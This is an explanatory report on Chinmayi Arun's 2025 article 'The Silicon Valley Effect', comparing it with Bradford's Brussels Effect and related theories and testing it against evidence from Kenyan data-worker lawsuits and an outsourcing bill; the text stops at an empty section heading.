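# Chinmayi Arun's "The Silicon Valley Effect": how technology companies shape AI regulation worldwide

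## The theories Arun answers: who writes the world's technology rules (2012 to 2023)

In *The Silicon Valley Effect*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun (2025) argues that the most influential artificial intelligence (AI) companies shape AI law worldwide, and the public debate about it, to protect their business interests. Arun is Executive Director of the Information Society Project at Yale Law School and a Research Scholar in Law there, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she is an affiliate.

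The article's title plays on the "Brussels Effect", law professor Anu Bradford's name for the spread of European Union (EU) rules beyond Europe. In the decade before Arun wrote, Bradford and others had asked which government's technology rules the rest of the world follows. Political economists meanwhile asked how companies profit from information and how the law helps them. Arun draws on both groups, but objects that scholars of global regulation look mainly at states and that political economists tend to rely on local remedies.

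### The Brussels Effect

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gives a commercial explanation for how EU rules take hold in countries that never agreed to them. A company must follow European rules to sell to European customers. If running one product line costs less than running two, the company follows those rules everywhere, and they become global without a treaty or a threat. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the argument, lists five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet before this happens.

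A jurisdiction that sets global rules needs a market that is large compared with what the exporter can sell elsewhere. The EU had about 500 million consumers when Bradford wrote, and few companies could afford to give them up. But American carmakers sold almost no cars there, so an EU directive on recycling old vehicles barely affected them, while Japanese and Korean manufacturers with a strong European presence adjusted. The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity: institutions with the expertise to write rules and the power to punish or shut out companies that break them. And it must prefer strict rules, because a company that follows the strictest rule can usually satisfy the laxer ones too. The United States set the global norms for consumer and environmental protection until the 1980s and lost that position as Europe became stricter.

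The target of the rule must also be unable to move away. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of toys or food, but capital can leave, so a European tax on financial transactions could send trading to other financial centres. Finally, the product or conduct must be hard or costly to vary by country, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. In 2001 the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which American authorities had cleared. This ended the deal worldwide, because two companies cannot merge in one market and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is cost, as when Dow Chemical made its entire production conform to EU chemicals law. Bradford's technical example was Google, which had difficulty isolating the data it collected from Europeans and so changed its practices globally.

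In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that non-divisibility is the part of the theory that explains the most. It also determines where the effect stops. Labour standards are divisible because a company can grant European hours and holidays in Europe and offer less elsewhere. The Brussels Effect therefore offers little to data workers outside Europe, who label, clean or moderate the data for training AI systems.

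Bradford calls the Brussels Effect de facto when companies apply EU rules worldwide while other countries' laws stay the same, and de jure when other legislatures copy the rules into their own statutes. The first can lead to the second, because an exporter that has already paid to comply has a reason to lobby its home government for the same standard, so that its domestic rivals bear the same burden. Copying is also convenient for countries with small administrations, because EU rules are detailed and available in many languages. Bradford rejected the charge of "regulatory imperialism", arguing that the EU wrote its rules mainly to build its own single market and gained its influence abroad largely as a by-product.

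### Data protection as the standard example

The EU adopted a Data Protection Directive in 1995 and replaced it in 2018 with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, including a right to have it erased. Personal data can leave the EU without further safeguards only if the European Commission judges the destination country's data protection adequate.

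It is easy to find states that have copied European privacy law. In *172 countries with data privacy laws*, Graham Greenleaf gives that total as of March 2025 and finds that an average of 5.4 countries a year had adopted such laws since 2020, compared with a long-run average of 3.3. These figures don't show where the content of the laws came from, but an earlier comparison by Greenleaf is better evidence of that. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, report that he took ten elements of the 1995 directive that were missing from older international privacy agreements and looked for them in 33 laws outside Europe. Nineteen of the laws had at least seven. In December 2024, Albania's parliament passed a law that explicitly aligns the country with the GDPR, according to the think tank CEPA. Some of this copying is due more to bargaining power than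 to the market mechanism in Bradford's theory, since a country that wins an adequacy decision keeps its data traffic with Europe.

The evidence on companies is more mixed. Jens Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages for two years from November 2017, before and after the GDPR took effect. Most American online services protected European consumers more than American ones. Google and Facebook, which issued seemingly GDPR-compliant policies worldwide, were outliers, according to a summary of the study in ProMarket. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues found more support for Bradford. They followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that sites cut their connections to outside technology providers after the GDPR took effect, including sites that served no Europeans and had no duty to comply.

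Both findings can be right. A website's connections are built into it, so having different ones for each region means paying to build the site twice, whereas a service can fairly cheaply grant a legal right to users in one region and withhold it in another. Bradford acknowledged in 2014 that new technology might make such separation easier. Peukert and colleagues also found that most web technology providers lost market share after the GDPR, while Google, the largest, gained a good deal. A strict public rule may therefore spread abroad and still leave the biggest company stronger.

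Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, distinguishes hardware from services in *Who's Rulin' Who?* (2024). She points out that Apple changed its proprietary connector worldwide after the EU ordered it off the European market. Platforms, by contrast, can reconfigure a service for one region at relatively low cost. Companies covered by the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, were introducing the features it required only for European users.

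### The 2022 forecast for the EU AI Act

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in August 2022. They worked from the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act, which the EU finalised in 2024. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. It required "high-risk" systems to undergo conformity assessments, which check them against set requirements before sale. These systems made up an estimated 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market and included AI in medical devices and software for hiring or managing workers. Chatbots and similar systems had to disclose to users that they were dealing with a machine, and most other AI faced no new duties.

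Siegmann and Anderljung reduced the de facto effect to a comparison of profits. A company that has already built an EU-compliant product will also sell it outside the EU if

R(c) − V(c) > R(n) − V(n) − F − D

Here R(c) and R(n) are the revenues outside the EU from the compliant and the non-compliant version, and V(c) and V(n) are the compliance costs that rise with sales of each. F is the fixed cost of adapting a separate version to other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. D is large when a rule requires a change early in development, such as in how a developer collects its data, and small when the developer only has to add a line of text at the start of a conversation.

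From this they tentatively expected a de facto effect for parts of the Act, especially among large American companies with high-risk systems. Medical devices, some worker management software and some legal technology were the most likely cases. Credit scoring and government uses were less likely because their markets are regional. The bans would probably have little such effect because they remove products from the market instead of changing them. The effect might also extend to models that developers can adapt to many uses, which the draft did not class as high-risk, if complying with EU requirements meant changing the models' basic design.

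They also expected other states to copy parts of the Act. They thought its requirements for high-risk systems could become an international gold standard, and that this might be the Act's most important effect. They considered China more likely to copy it than the US federal government, although they doubted that Beijing would restrain its own uses of AI.

In this forecast, companies mostly weigh costs under a given rule. But Siegmann and Anderljung also noted that Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind had objected to a clause requiring error-free training data, and that the French presidency of the EU Council proposed softening it in early 2022. They did not claim that the objections caused the proposal, but they suggested that AI companies outside Europe might want to take a larger part in EU rule-making, given how far the rules could reach. This is awkward for a theory centred on states,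 because companies gain more from influencing EU rules in Brussels as those rules spread further.

### Digital empires

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford extended her analysis from one regulator to three "digital empires", whose models she described in a conversation with Justin Hendrix (2023). The United States has a market-driven model that prizes free speech and innovation and leaves companies largely alone. Under China's state-driven model, the government uses technology for surveillance and censorship as well as growth. The EU's rights-driven model limits corporate power. The United States exports its companies' private power, China exports its infrastructure, and the EU exports its regulation. A single country can import all three, with American platforms running over Chinese networks under a European-style privacy law. In Bradford's account, India's privacy law follows the GDPR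 closely but adds strict rules on keeping data in the country, which she associates with China.

Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz call China's influence on data governance abroad the "Beijing Effect." In their paper of the same name, they argue that this influence arises because Chinese companies build digital infrastructure that governments in emerging economies want, while the Chinese party-state keeps varying degrees of control over those companies.

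Bradford's book begins from the concentration of power in a few large technology companies, as Erik Tuchtfeld noted in a review. She told Hendrix she was concerned that the companies are ultimately "the true digital empires", and that democracies could lose a "vertical" battle against them as well as the "horizontal" one against China. But she traced the companies' freedom to a political choice, citing Section 230, the American statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In her view, Congress can rewrite such laws.

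The state is the main actor in all of these theories. Under the Brussels Effect, the EU writes a rule, and companies carry it abroad and may lobby their home governments to adopt it. Siegmann and Anderljung ask which governments' rules will spread. Erie and Streinz give companies the largest role, as the main drivers of the Beijing Effect, but place a government behind them. Cohen's central criticism of *Digital Empires* is that Bradford treats state sovereignty as "challenged but essentially unchanged" and gives technology companies a lesser, more constrained kind of agency.

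### Law that builds markets

Cohen's alternative comes from her book *Between Truth and Power* (2019), a study of informational capitalism, an economy in which profit comes chiefly from collecting, controlling and processing information. She argues that law helps to make companies what they are, whereas it is commonly seen as a restraint on companies that would exist anyway. In her review of Bradford, she wrote that American regulators not only defer to private business but also define markets, grant essential immunities and keep the definition of unlawful conduct narrow.

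Bradford describes Section 230 as government stepping back, but on Cohen's account it is an intervention, because an immunity is a legal asset that public authority gives to one group of businesses. A company whose profits depend on favourable law has reason to seek and defend particular rules, rather than just oppose new ones. Cohen's essay *Introduction*, which draws on the book, describes legal institutions as arenas where interested parties fight over what counts as normal economic activity and what counts as harm. Amy Kapczynski preferred the book to Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* partly because Zuboff had missed the part that law plays in building and maintaining private power.

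Cohen added that digital services are hard for any single local authority to oversee because they depend on data, labour and software spread over many countries. Regulators have also handed much of the compliance work to the companies themselves and to the auditors and vendors around them, often without effective public supervision. Cohen thanked Arun, among other scholars, for comments on the review.

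Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias place the same business in a longer history. They use "data colonialism" to mean the appropriation of human life by turning it into data. In their theory, technology companies treat people's movements, friendships and work as raw material they can simply take, much as historical colonisers took land, labour and minerals. The taking must serve the same purpose for the theory to hold, but it need not involve the same violence. They developed the theory in a 2018 article and in two books, *The Costs of Connection* and *Data Grab*, which The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* dates to 2019 and 2023. Arun reviewed *Data Grab* for the website Lawfare in March 2025. Bradford's empires are governments that export models of regulation, whereas in data colonialism the colonisers are companies, and the theory concerns what they take from people more than which rules they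 follow.

Arun herself studies the transnational legal order, which is a body of rules and legal practice, from treaties to domestic statutes, that governs one subject across several countries. The order for data protection, for example, includes the non-binding privacy principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued in 1980, a binding Council of Europe convention of 1981, the GDPR, the Commission's adequacy decisions and well over a hundred national statutes. It also includes private contracts. Siegmann and Anderljung mention that Microsoft requires all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR. No single government wrote all these rules, and a company can try to influence them through a treaty, a statute or the terms of its own contracts.

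## The article of 2025: its argument and its reception

Arun drafted *The Silicon Valley Effect* in 2023 and 2024, according to the Berkman Klein Center. In October 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published her essay *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism* (2024), in which she explained the economic pressures on AI companies and promised further work on how they shape the law. The article's manuscript was on SSRN, a research repository, by January 2025, when the Berkman Klein Center announced it. Her Lawfare review of *Data Grab*, *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech* (2025), appeared in March, and the *Stanford Journal of International Law* had published the article by April. She states her thesis and remedy in the article's abstract, and explains corporate imperialism, with most of her examples, in the Carnegie essay.

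### From supply chains to law

The argument starts with how AI companies make their products. In the Carnegie essay, Arun cites Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's study of Amazon's Echo speaker, which follows the device from lithium and cobalt mines through Chinese factories to the people who clear away the toxic waste. AI also relies on workers, many in developing countries, who label training data. The companies also look for customers abroad as they reach the limits of their first markets.

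These pressures push companies towards regulatory arbitrage, which means moving work, tests or sales to the countries with the most permissive laws. Arun argues that if one state protects data workers, a company can hire in another, and if one state bans an AI product, the company can sell it elsewhere. She therefore expects the business model itself to harm people who have no state to protect them.

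Arun calls this expansion corporate imperialism. She takes the idea from Hannah Arendt, who wrote that imperialism began when capitalists reached the national limits of economic growth. Unlike politicians, who work within a territory and an election cycle, a company can move between countries and outlast governments.

Arbitrage works only while some countries stay permissive, so companies have a reason to keep them that way. In the article's abstract, Arun writes that legal orders influenced by the industry, including domestic regulation and treaties, protect its products and practices. According to the Carnegie essay, companies lobby governments and cultivate elites and civil society groups who can help them sway lawmakers. They keep a presence at international bodies, as Microsoft does with its office at the United Nations (UN). They also influence the debate from which regulators take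 their priorities, and Arun observes that policy discussions of AI seldom cover the labour and materials behind it. In the Lawfare review, she adds that companies lobby at the World Trade Organization.

Arun's main illustration comes from her own experience. When she first met Facebook's head of public policy in India, a well-connected lawyer, the lawyer worked from a shared office with one assistant. Within five years the lawyer's team filled its own office in central Delhi, and Arun found it impossible to work on technology policy there without feeling the companies' influence. The story shows how much Facebook would spend on influence, but not which Indian rules changed as a result. Agenda-setting is even harder to document, because a regulator's decision to study one harm and ignore another leaves little evidence.

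Arun then argues that countries with strong regulators are also at risk. As the industry grows, she writes in the article's abstract, it can overwhelm regulators that could at first resist it, and even "strong" states are "one election away from vulnerability". But a company may become rich enough to outspend a regulator, or voters may elect a government that wants less regulation for its own reasons. Weaker regulation after an election therefore supports her thesis only if there is evidence that companies helped cause it.

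### Pesticides and the remedy

Arun compares AI products with pesticides to explain why people in well-regulated countries should care. American law bans some pesticides at home, but manufacturers export them, and they can return to American consumers on imported food. Governments sometimes act together against such products, as they did with the insecticide DDT, and Arun suggests that regulators look for "the algorithmic equivalent of DDT".

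The comparison works best for data, because developers can copy an old dataset into new systems in any country. Arun gives the example of official records that once listed Nelson Mandela as a terrorist. An AI system trained on outdated versions could keep flagging him and people connected with him. She also expects persecution abroad to affect richer countries through asylum seekers, crime and terrorism, but these have many other causes, and she does not estimate how much AI contributes.

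The DDT example also points to Arun's remedy. In the abstract, she urges strong states to stop relying solely on domestic regulation and to develop "transnationally harmonized legal orders in the public interest". She gives activists similar advice in the Lawfare review, where she argues that local campaigns against facial recognition, or against treating workers as independent contractors, will struggle unless they work together across borders.

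Her own account of the problem makes this remedy difficult. If companies already influence treaties, a harmonised rule lets them weaken one text instead of fighting in many countries. A rule weakened this way would by definition not be "in the public interest", but it is hard to give someone the power to prevent the weakening. Rivalry between states is another obstacle. Huq (2025), a University of Chicago law professor who reviewed Bradford's *Digital Empires*, expects the conflict between the United States and China to limit agreement to less important questions, and concludes that ambitions for global convergence "should be modest". A smaller group of like-minded states could still coordinate, but companies could then move their work to states outside it.

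### Arun's criticism of earlier theories

Arun objects to the focus on states because it hides the industry's influence on public debate and on foreign and domestic policy. This objection applies more to Bradford than to *The Beijing Effect*, whose account of Chinese companies is based partly on four years of fieldwork in one host country.

Arun accepts most of the theory of data colonialism but disputes its emphasis. In the Carnegie essay she notes that Couldry and Mejias place the data empires in the United States and China and describe how both countries use trade negotiations to keep developing countries open to the data business. She wants closer attention to the companies and the forces that drive them. Companies already do most of the colonising in Couldry and Mejias's theory, however, which limits the force of her criticism.

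The Lawfare review contains stronger objections. Arun argues that data is not a raw material waiting to be collected, because whoever designs a dataset decides how to classify the people in it. She compares the harm to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers, rather than to stealing its land. She also finds Couldry and Mejias too optimistic about law, which they mostly treat as a protection. Proposition 22, a California law that she attributes to company lobbying, lets Uber and Lyft avoid employee protections by classifying their workers as independent contractors. Contract and trade secret law give companies exclusive control over the data they gather. Arun takes Cohen's view that law builds markets and applies it across borders.

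### A ban and a labour law

Applying Bradford's conditions to a state that bans an AI product, or passes a law to protect its data workers, shows where her theory and Arun's differ. This application is the report's own analysis, not a claim by Bradford or Arun.

A ban leaves a company with no compliant version of the product to sell anywhere. In Siegmann and Anderljung's inequality, R(c) and V(c) both become zero, and D disappears because the company maintains only one version. It withdraws the product everywhere only if

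0 > R(n) − V(n) − F

or in other words, only if foreign revenue would not cover the cost of meeting foreign rules. The condition that fails is non-divisibility, because the company can stop selling in one country and carry on in the next.

A law on data work meets fewer of the conditions. Data workers mostly stay where they are, but the law targets the company, which can place its next contract in another country. A country that supplies labour also lacks the leverage of a large market, because a company that leaves can probably find other workers, whereas a company that leaves the EU loses revenue it cannot replace. Bradford has said that labour standards are also divisible.

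Neither theory, then, predicts that market forces will carry these laws abroad. Bradford's conditions imply only that the rule stops at the border, whereas Arun also expects the product or the work to move to permissive countries and the companies to lobby against stricter laws there. A rise in foreign sales, trials or contracts after a ban at home would support Arun's theory, as would lobbying of the receiving government. Foreign sales that merely continued would fit both theories equally well.

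The comparison also suggests a remedy that does not require countries to harmonise their laws. A state with a large consumer market could bar any AI system whose developer had mistreated data workers anywhere in the world. Bradford's conditions could then hold again, because the rule would depend on consumers, who do not move elsewhere, and on training data, which a company is unlikely to prepare twice. The state would still need some way to inspect workplaces abroad.

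### Reception and parallel work

The article has had little documented reception. The Berkman Klein Center, one of Arun's own institutions, publicised it twice. MediaWell, a research site of the Social Science Research Council, lists it without discussing it. Arun (2025) wrote on Bluesky that she had discussed the Silicon Valley Effect with a class at Tulane's law school in March and would speak about it at a symposium in Washington. The Georgetown Journal of International Law (GJIL) organised the symposium, and the symposium's programme lists her on a panel about emerging technologies and the Global South. A brief search of the web and preprints found no scholarly work that cites the article, but a full citation count would be stronger evidence.

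Arun also stated her thesis more boldly on Bluesky. In May 2025 she wrote that Silicon Valley "operates like a fourth digital empire", alongside Bradford's three. That November she said she had written that the effect "would eventually overpower even strong jurisdictions", whereas in the abstract she says only that the industry "can" overwhelm regulators. In March 2025 she had recalled how much pushback "this framing" received a year earlier, without naming the critics or their objections. That post linked to the Carnegie essay, so the remark concerns corporate imperialism rather than the article.

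Other scholars have reached similar views, apparently without drawing on her article. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, comes closest. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay released as a preprint in May, Chesterman (2025) suggested that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power rather than between East and West or North and South. The published version, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), does not cite Arun in any of its 117 notes.

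Chesterman gives governments more of the blame. Outside the EU, he argues, states have been wary of regulating AI because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. That fear may lead a government to keep its law permissive without any lobbying, so it is a rival explanation for some of what Arun attributes to corporate influence. Chesterman also argues that users have an interest in constraining AI but lack the leverage, which lies with companies that have no interest in limiting their profits. He doubts that international organisations can correct this mismatch, partly because bodies like the UN are often poorly suited to having companies participate directly.

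*Don’t ask permission, don’t ask forgiveness*, a 2026 essay, describes a "Silicon Valley Consensus" built around venture capital, the high-risk investment that funds start-ups. Investors push companies to grow so fast that governments end up legalising what has already happened. Uber and Airbnb, for example, defied local laws and won many customers, and governments then created new legal categories for them. Lobbying comes last in this sequence, whereas Arun holds that favourable law also helps make the business possible in the first place. The essay's main text does not cite her.

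Schramm's *Infrastructural Ordering* (2026) examines a power that companies can exercise without any change in the law. He argues that companies take part in global governance when others depend on their systems and cannot easily replace them, as with satellite networks and the large AI models on which other products run. In his leading example, Ukrainian forces preparing to strike Russian positions in Crimea in autumn 2022 found that they had no Starlink satellite connection in some areas. Elon Musk, who controls the network, later indicated that he had declined to activate it there, rather than switched it off. Schramm's opening pages cite Cohen but not Arun.

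This agreement gives Arun's argument some support, but less than three separate bodies of evidence would, because the writers discuss many of the same companies and draw on overlapping literature.

### Objections to the concept

Companies seldom change the law without a state's involvement. The historian Quinn Slobodian argues in The Ideas Letter that Bradford's digital empires already combine government and corporate power, and that states have become much better at blocking digital services and forcing private providers to obey. China has gone furthest. Its crackdown from 2020 to 2023 cut the share value of technology companies by trillions of dollars, as Chesterman recounts, and Alibaba split into six parts.

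Arun's best reply is that her thesis concerns whose interests the law serves, and that lobbying necessarily works through states. But this makes the thesis harder to test. A government may have its own reasons for wanting its AI companies to dominate abroad. It will then press for the same permissive rules as the companies, and the outcome alone cannot show whether the government or the companies led. Cases in which governments and companies want different things are more informative.

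In one such case, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its competitor OpenAI apparently moved quickly to replace it, according to Schramm, who cites reporting from March 2026. Here a company wanted stricter limits than the state did. AI companies also disagreed with one another, which complicates a theory that attributes a single effect to all of Silicon Valley.

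In the Carnegie essay, however, Arun repeats the point from her earlier article *Facebook's Faces* that companies are not homogeneous, and that regulators can strengthen the internal teams whose job is to make products less harmful. Her theory also rests on competition and does not require companies to share a plan. If one company turns down profitable work, a rival has a reason to accept it, as OpenAI apparently did.

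Competition explains less about the law itself, because rivals may want opposite rules. Even within venture capital, according to *Don’t ask permission, don’t ask forgiveness*, investors' trade associations want the government out of the way, while the companies those investors fund seek favourable treatment from it. The Silicon Valley Effect should therefore be strongest where the large companies agree, perhaps on limiting their liability, and weaker where a rule helps one company and harms another.

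Slobodian mainly objects to the word "empire". He accepts that it can mobilise people, but thinks that applying it to transnational corporate power "adds little analytically". He points out that people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most users enjoy companies' services and do not notice the companies harvesting their data. Many people in rich countries also own technology shares through their pensions. Slobodian does not discuss Arun, but the same objection could also be made against her talk of corporate imperialism and a fourth digital empire. Critics of regulation use similar language. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a think tank paper, accuses the EU of "regulatory imperialism" and urges poorer countries not to adopt European AI rules wholesale.

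Arun can answer that she uses the word for a specific mechanism, in which companies that outgrow their home market expand abroad and seek out permissive law. Researchers can check whether companies do this. Many of her examples also concern miners and data workers, to whom Slobodian's points about pleasure and pensions hardly apply. But a plainer word would describe the mechanism just as well.

Slobodian's history could also improve Arun's account. Empires usually governed through local intermediaries, known as compradors, and Facebook's choice of a well-connected lawyer to run its policy work in Delhi fits that pattern better than it fits conquest. Slobodian also draws a different remedy from the past. In the 1970s and 1980s, Latin American governments campaigned together for a New International Information Order to end the industrial countries' control of communications and news and protect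 their own national autonomy. Governments that followed their example today might cooperate to keep their rules different, whereas Arun wants them to harmonise.

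## Evidence from the Global South: labour, trials and local law (2018 to 2026)

Kenya is the best place to test Arun's theory, because data workers, companies, courts and politicians there have fought since 2022 over who is responsible for outsourced work. Her central claim is that companies shape the law, and the only direct evidence for it would be a law that changed, or nearly changed, because companies wanted it to. Low pay and trauma are instead evidence of harm, and the relocation of work may be evidence of regulatory arbitrage.

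### Harm to data workers

OpenAI used Kenyan workers to label toxic content for ChatGPT. It hired them through Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large operation in Nairobi. Arun recounts in the Carnegie essay that the workers earned less than $2 an hour and spent hours viewing abusive and disturbing material, with limited time for each decision. They said their mental health support was inadequate, contrary to the company's account.

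Sama also did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, as Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. The moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour to watch videos of rapes, murders and war crimes, according to Perrigo (2024) in *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*. Some had thought they were applying for call centre jobs. Many developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and Sama dismissed some who had pressed for better conditions and planned a strike. Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, deny wrongdoing, and Meta says it did not employ the moderators directly.

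The labour rights group Equidem found similar harm in a 2025 survey of 76 data workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that the survey identified 60 severe incidents of psychological harm, including post-traumatic stress and substance dependence. Some workers had 50 seconds to assess each item and contracts as short as five days. Equidem counted incidents rather than people, and 76 workers are too few to show how common such harm is, but the survey suggests that the problem extends beyond one contractor.

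### Meta in the Kenyan courts

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated content for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health support. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over companies incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from the case. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, the judge was partly persuaded by Meta's extensive business in Kenya, where it offers its products to the public and earns advertising revenue.

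By then, Meta had decided to close the moderation hub that Sama ran. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal and alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. A judge held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they reviewed content in Facebook's own software. The parties tried mediation that August, but it failed, and the workers' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of buying time. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed.

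The third case concerns users rather than workers. In November 2021 a group of men shot and killed Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, outside his home. Three weeks earlier, people had begun using Facebook posts to incite others against him as an ethnic Tigrayan. His son sued Meta in December 2022, together with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group, and a legal adviser at Amnesty International who had also been a target of false posts. They argue that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful content during the war in Tigray.

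Meta argued that its terms of service require such disputes to be heard in an American court. According to Gathimba (2026) in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Kenya's High Court rejected this argument in April 2025 because Facebook was operating a content review centre in Nairobi when the case was filed. The next hearing was scheduled for 12 November 2026, to consider only whether the petitioners could add new evidence.

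Meta earns advertising revenue wherever it has many users, so it cannot avoid the first judge's reasoning without giving up the market, but it can avoid the High Court's reasoning by keeping its review centres out of the country. Kenyan judges repeatedly took the workers' side on jurisdiction, which qualifies Arun's expectation that the business harms people who have no state to protect them. But these rulings mostly decided where Meta could be sued, and in March 2026, nearly four years after Motaung filed his case, all three cases were still in progress.

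### Moving the work

Meta did move its content moderation. In *Kenya*, SOMO, a Dutch group that researches and campaigns on corporate power, cites a media investigation that traced the work to Ghana. Mutemi told SOMO that Meta's departure had frightened other governments. The sequence fits Arun's account of arbitrage, although it doesn't show that Meta chose Ghana because of its laws.

Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama announced the redundancies in April 2026, after losing another Meta contract it had tried to keep. Jacobin's *Big Tech’s Cross-Border Abuses Demand an International Response* presents Meta's exit as a retreat from legal liability. But Meta had remained a client for almost four years after Motaung sued, so the lawsuits alone do not explain the timing.

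Cheap labour and permissive law are also separate reasons for a company to choose a country. Julian Posada studied people who annotate and verify data for three major platforms in Latin America. As Arun reports, he concluded that countries in crisis supply American technology companies with cheap labour, often hired through intermediaries. These workers cannot bargain collectively because they see one another as competitors. The study is good evidence of exploitation, but a company looking for low wages would go to a country in crisis even if its labour law were strict.

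The classification of workers is closer to regulatory arbitrage, because the saving comes partly from the workers' legal category and not only from poverty in their country. Aguilar writes that Kenyans on Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, earn $1.50 to $2 an hour, while Americans may earn $15 or more for identical work. The companies treat workers abroad as independent contractors, which lets them avoid minimum wages and collective bargaining rights.

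A common minimum standard would make such moves less profitable. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It requires governments to take measures to classify platform workers correctly, and it covers online data labelling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). This is the kind of harmonised law that Arun recommends. It could help workers on Remotasks, but perhaps not those at Sama, an outsourcing company that employed its staff directly. Companies could still send work to countries that don't ratify the convention.

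Arun's examples from India and Argentina concern trials rather than labour. Microsoft first piloted Sydney, the chatbot in its Bing search engine, in India. Citing Business Today, she writes that Microsoft appears to have ignored Indian users' complaints about disturbing conversations until *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described his own. If so, the company listened to some users more than others, but this would be arbitrage only if Microsoft had picked India because its rules were looser.

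In the Argentine province of Salta, the Ministry of Early Childhood worked with Microsoft on a system to predict which girls and young women were likely to become pregnant as teenagers. Arun relies on Not My AI, a project of the group Coding Rights and the activist Paz Peña. Critics asked why the system covered only women, how it linked the data to pregnancy and what officials would do with the predictions, and much of this remains unclear. The case shows a risk of harm, and it shows a government willingly working with Microsoft, which did not need to change any law to run the project.

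### The Kenyan outsourcing bill

In November 2024, two months after the Court of Appeal ruling, Kenya's Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, published a bill that bears directly on the workers' cases. *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), as reproduced by the parliamentary bill tracker Mzalendo, would add a section on outsourcing companies to the Employment Act. These companies would have to provide their employees with the tools they need, even if another business owns the tools. They would also have to answer any claim connected with an employee's contract, and could not argue in their defence that someone else benefited from the work.

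Most commentators read this as immunity for the outsourcing companies' clients. Perrigo wrote that the text explicitly keeps companies like Meta and OpenAI out of lawsuits against their contractors. Thirty-four tech workers who petitioned the High Court argue that the text makes the contractor solely liable, according to *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law* (Wanjiku, 2025).

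The published text, however, does not bar claims against a client or say that the contractor alone is liable. A court could still infer that the contractor is the only responsible employer, which would undermine the "true employer" ruling. Or it could decide that the section only removes one of the contractor's defences. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* took roughly the second view and reported concern that the bill might deter outsourcing firms.

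The difference matters to workers because those who could sue only their contractor might win and find that it had no money left. In *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, Perrigo (2026) reported that Sama was winding down its operations. Mutemi does not expect the bill to stop the existing cases, because they rest on constitutional rights as well as employment law.

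Kenyan politicians were open about wanting to help Sama and Meta. In December 2024 President William Ruto told Sama's representatives at a public meeting that "we have changed the law", and that nobody would take them to court again. Both claims were wrong, since the bill had not passed and would make Sama more answerable. He added that Sama had been planning to move to Uganda. SOMO reports that at another event, attended by the Meta executive Nick Clegg, Ruto thanked Meta for considering Kenya for outsourced work and said the government was rewriting its legislation to make such work easier.

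Cheruiyot wrote that "industry players" had asked for the change but did not name them. According to Kenyans.co.ke, he described the whole bill as a set of laws that industry wanted reviewed and that the trade ministry had collated. Nderi (2025) reported in *Kenya* that the workers, in their petition, blame intense lobbying by major technology companies and their local contractors. Meta told Perrigo that it had not advocated for the changes. Jacobin later wrote that Meta was "reportedly" lobbying to limit this kind of liability.

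The evidence therefore shows that the outsourcing industry asked for a change and the government agreed, but not that Meta took part. SOMO suggests that Meta may never have needed to ask, because its contractors had already made clear that the work could go elsewhere. That is plausible, but if both lobbying and its absence count as influence, the theory becomes very hard to disprove. Ruto also had his own motive, since he had campaigned on economic transformation and wanted jobs for young Kenyans. Still, he cited a threat to relocate as a reason to change the law, which is the kind of pressure Arun describes.

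Workers' groups opposed the bill early. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025) reports that they sent the Senate four memoranda proposing changes and that the Senate adopted none of them. The Senate passed the bill on 7 August 2025 and sent it to the National Assembly. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that parliament approved it in August 2026. Mzalendo's record ends with the Senate vote and shows no presidential assent, so it is uncertain whether the bill has become law.

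### Other attempts at influence

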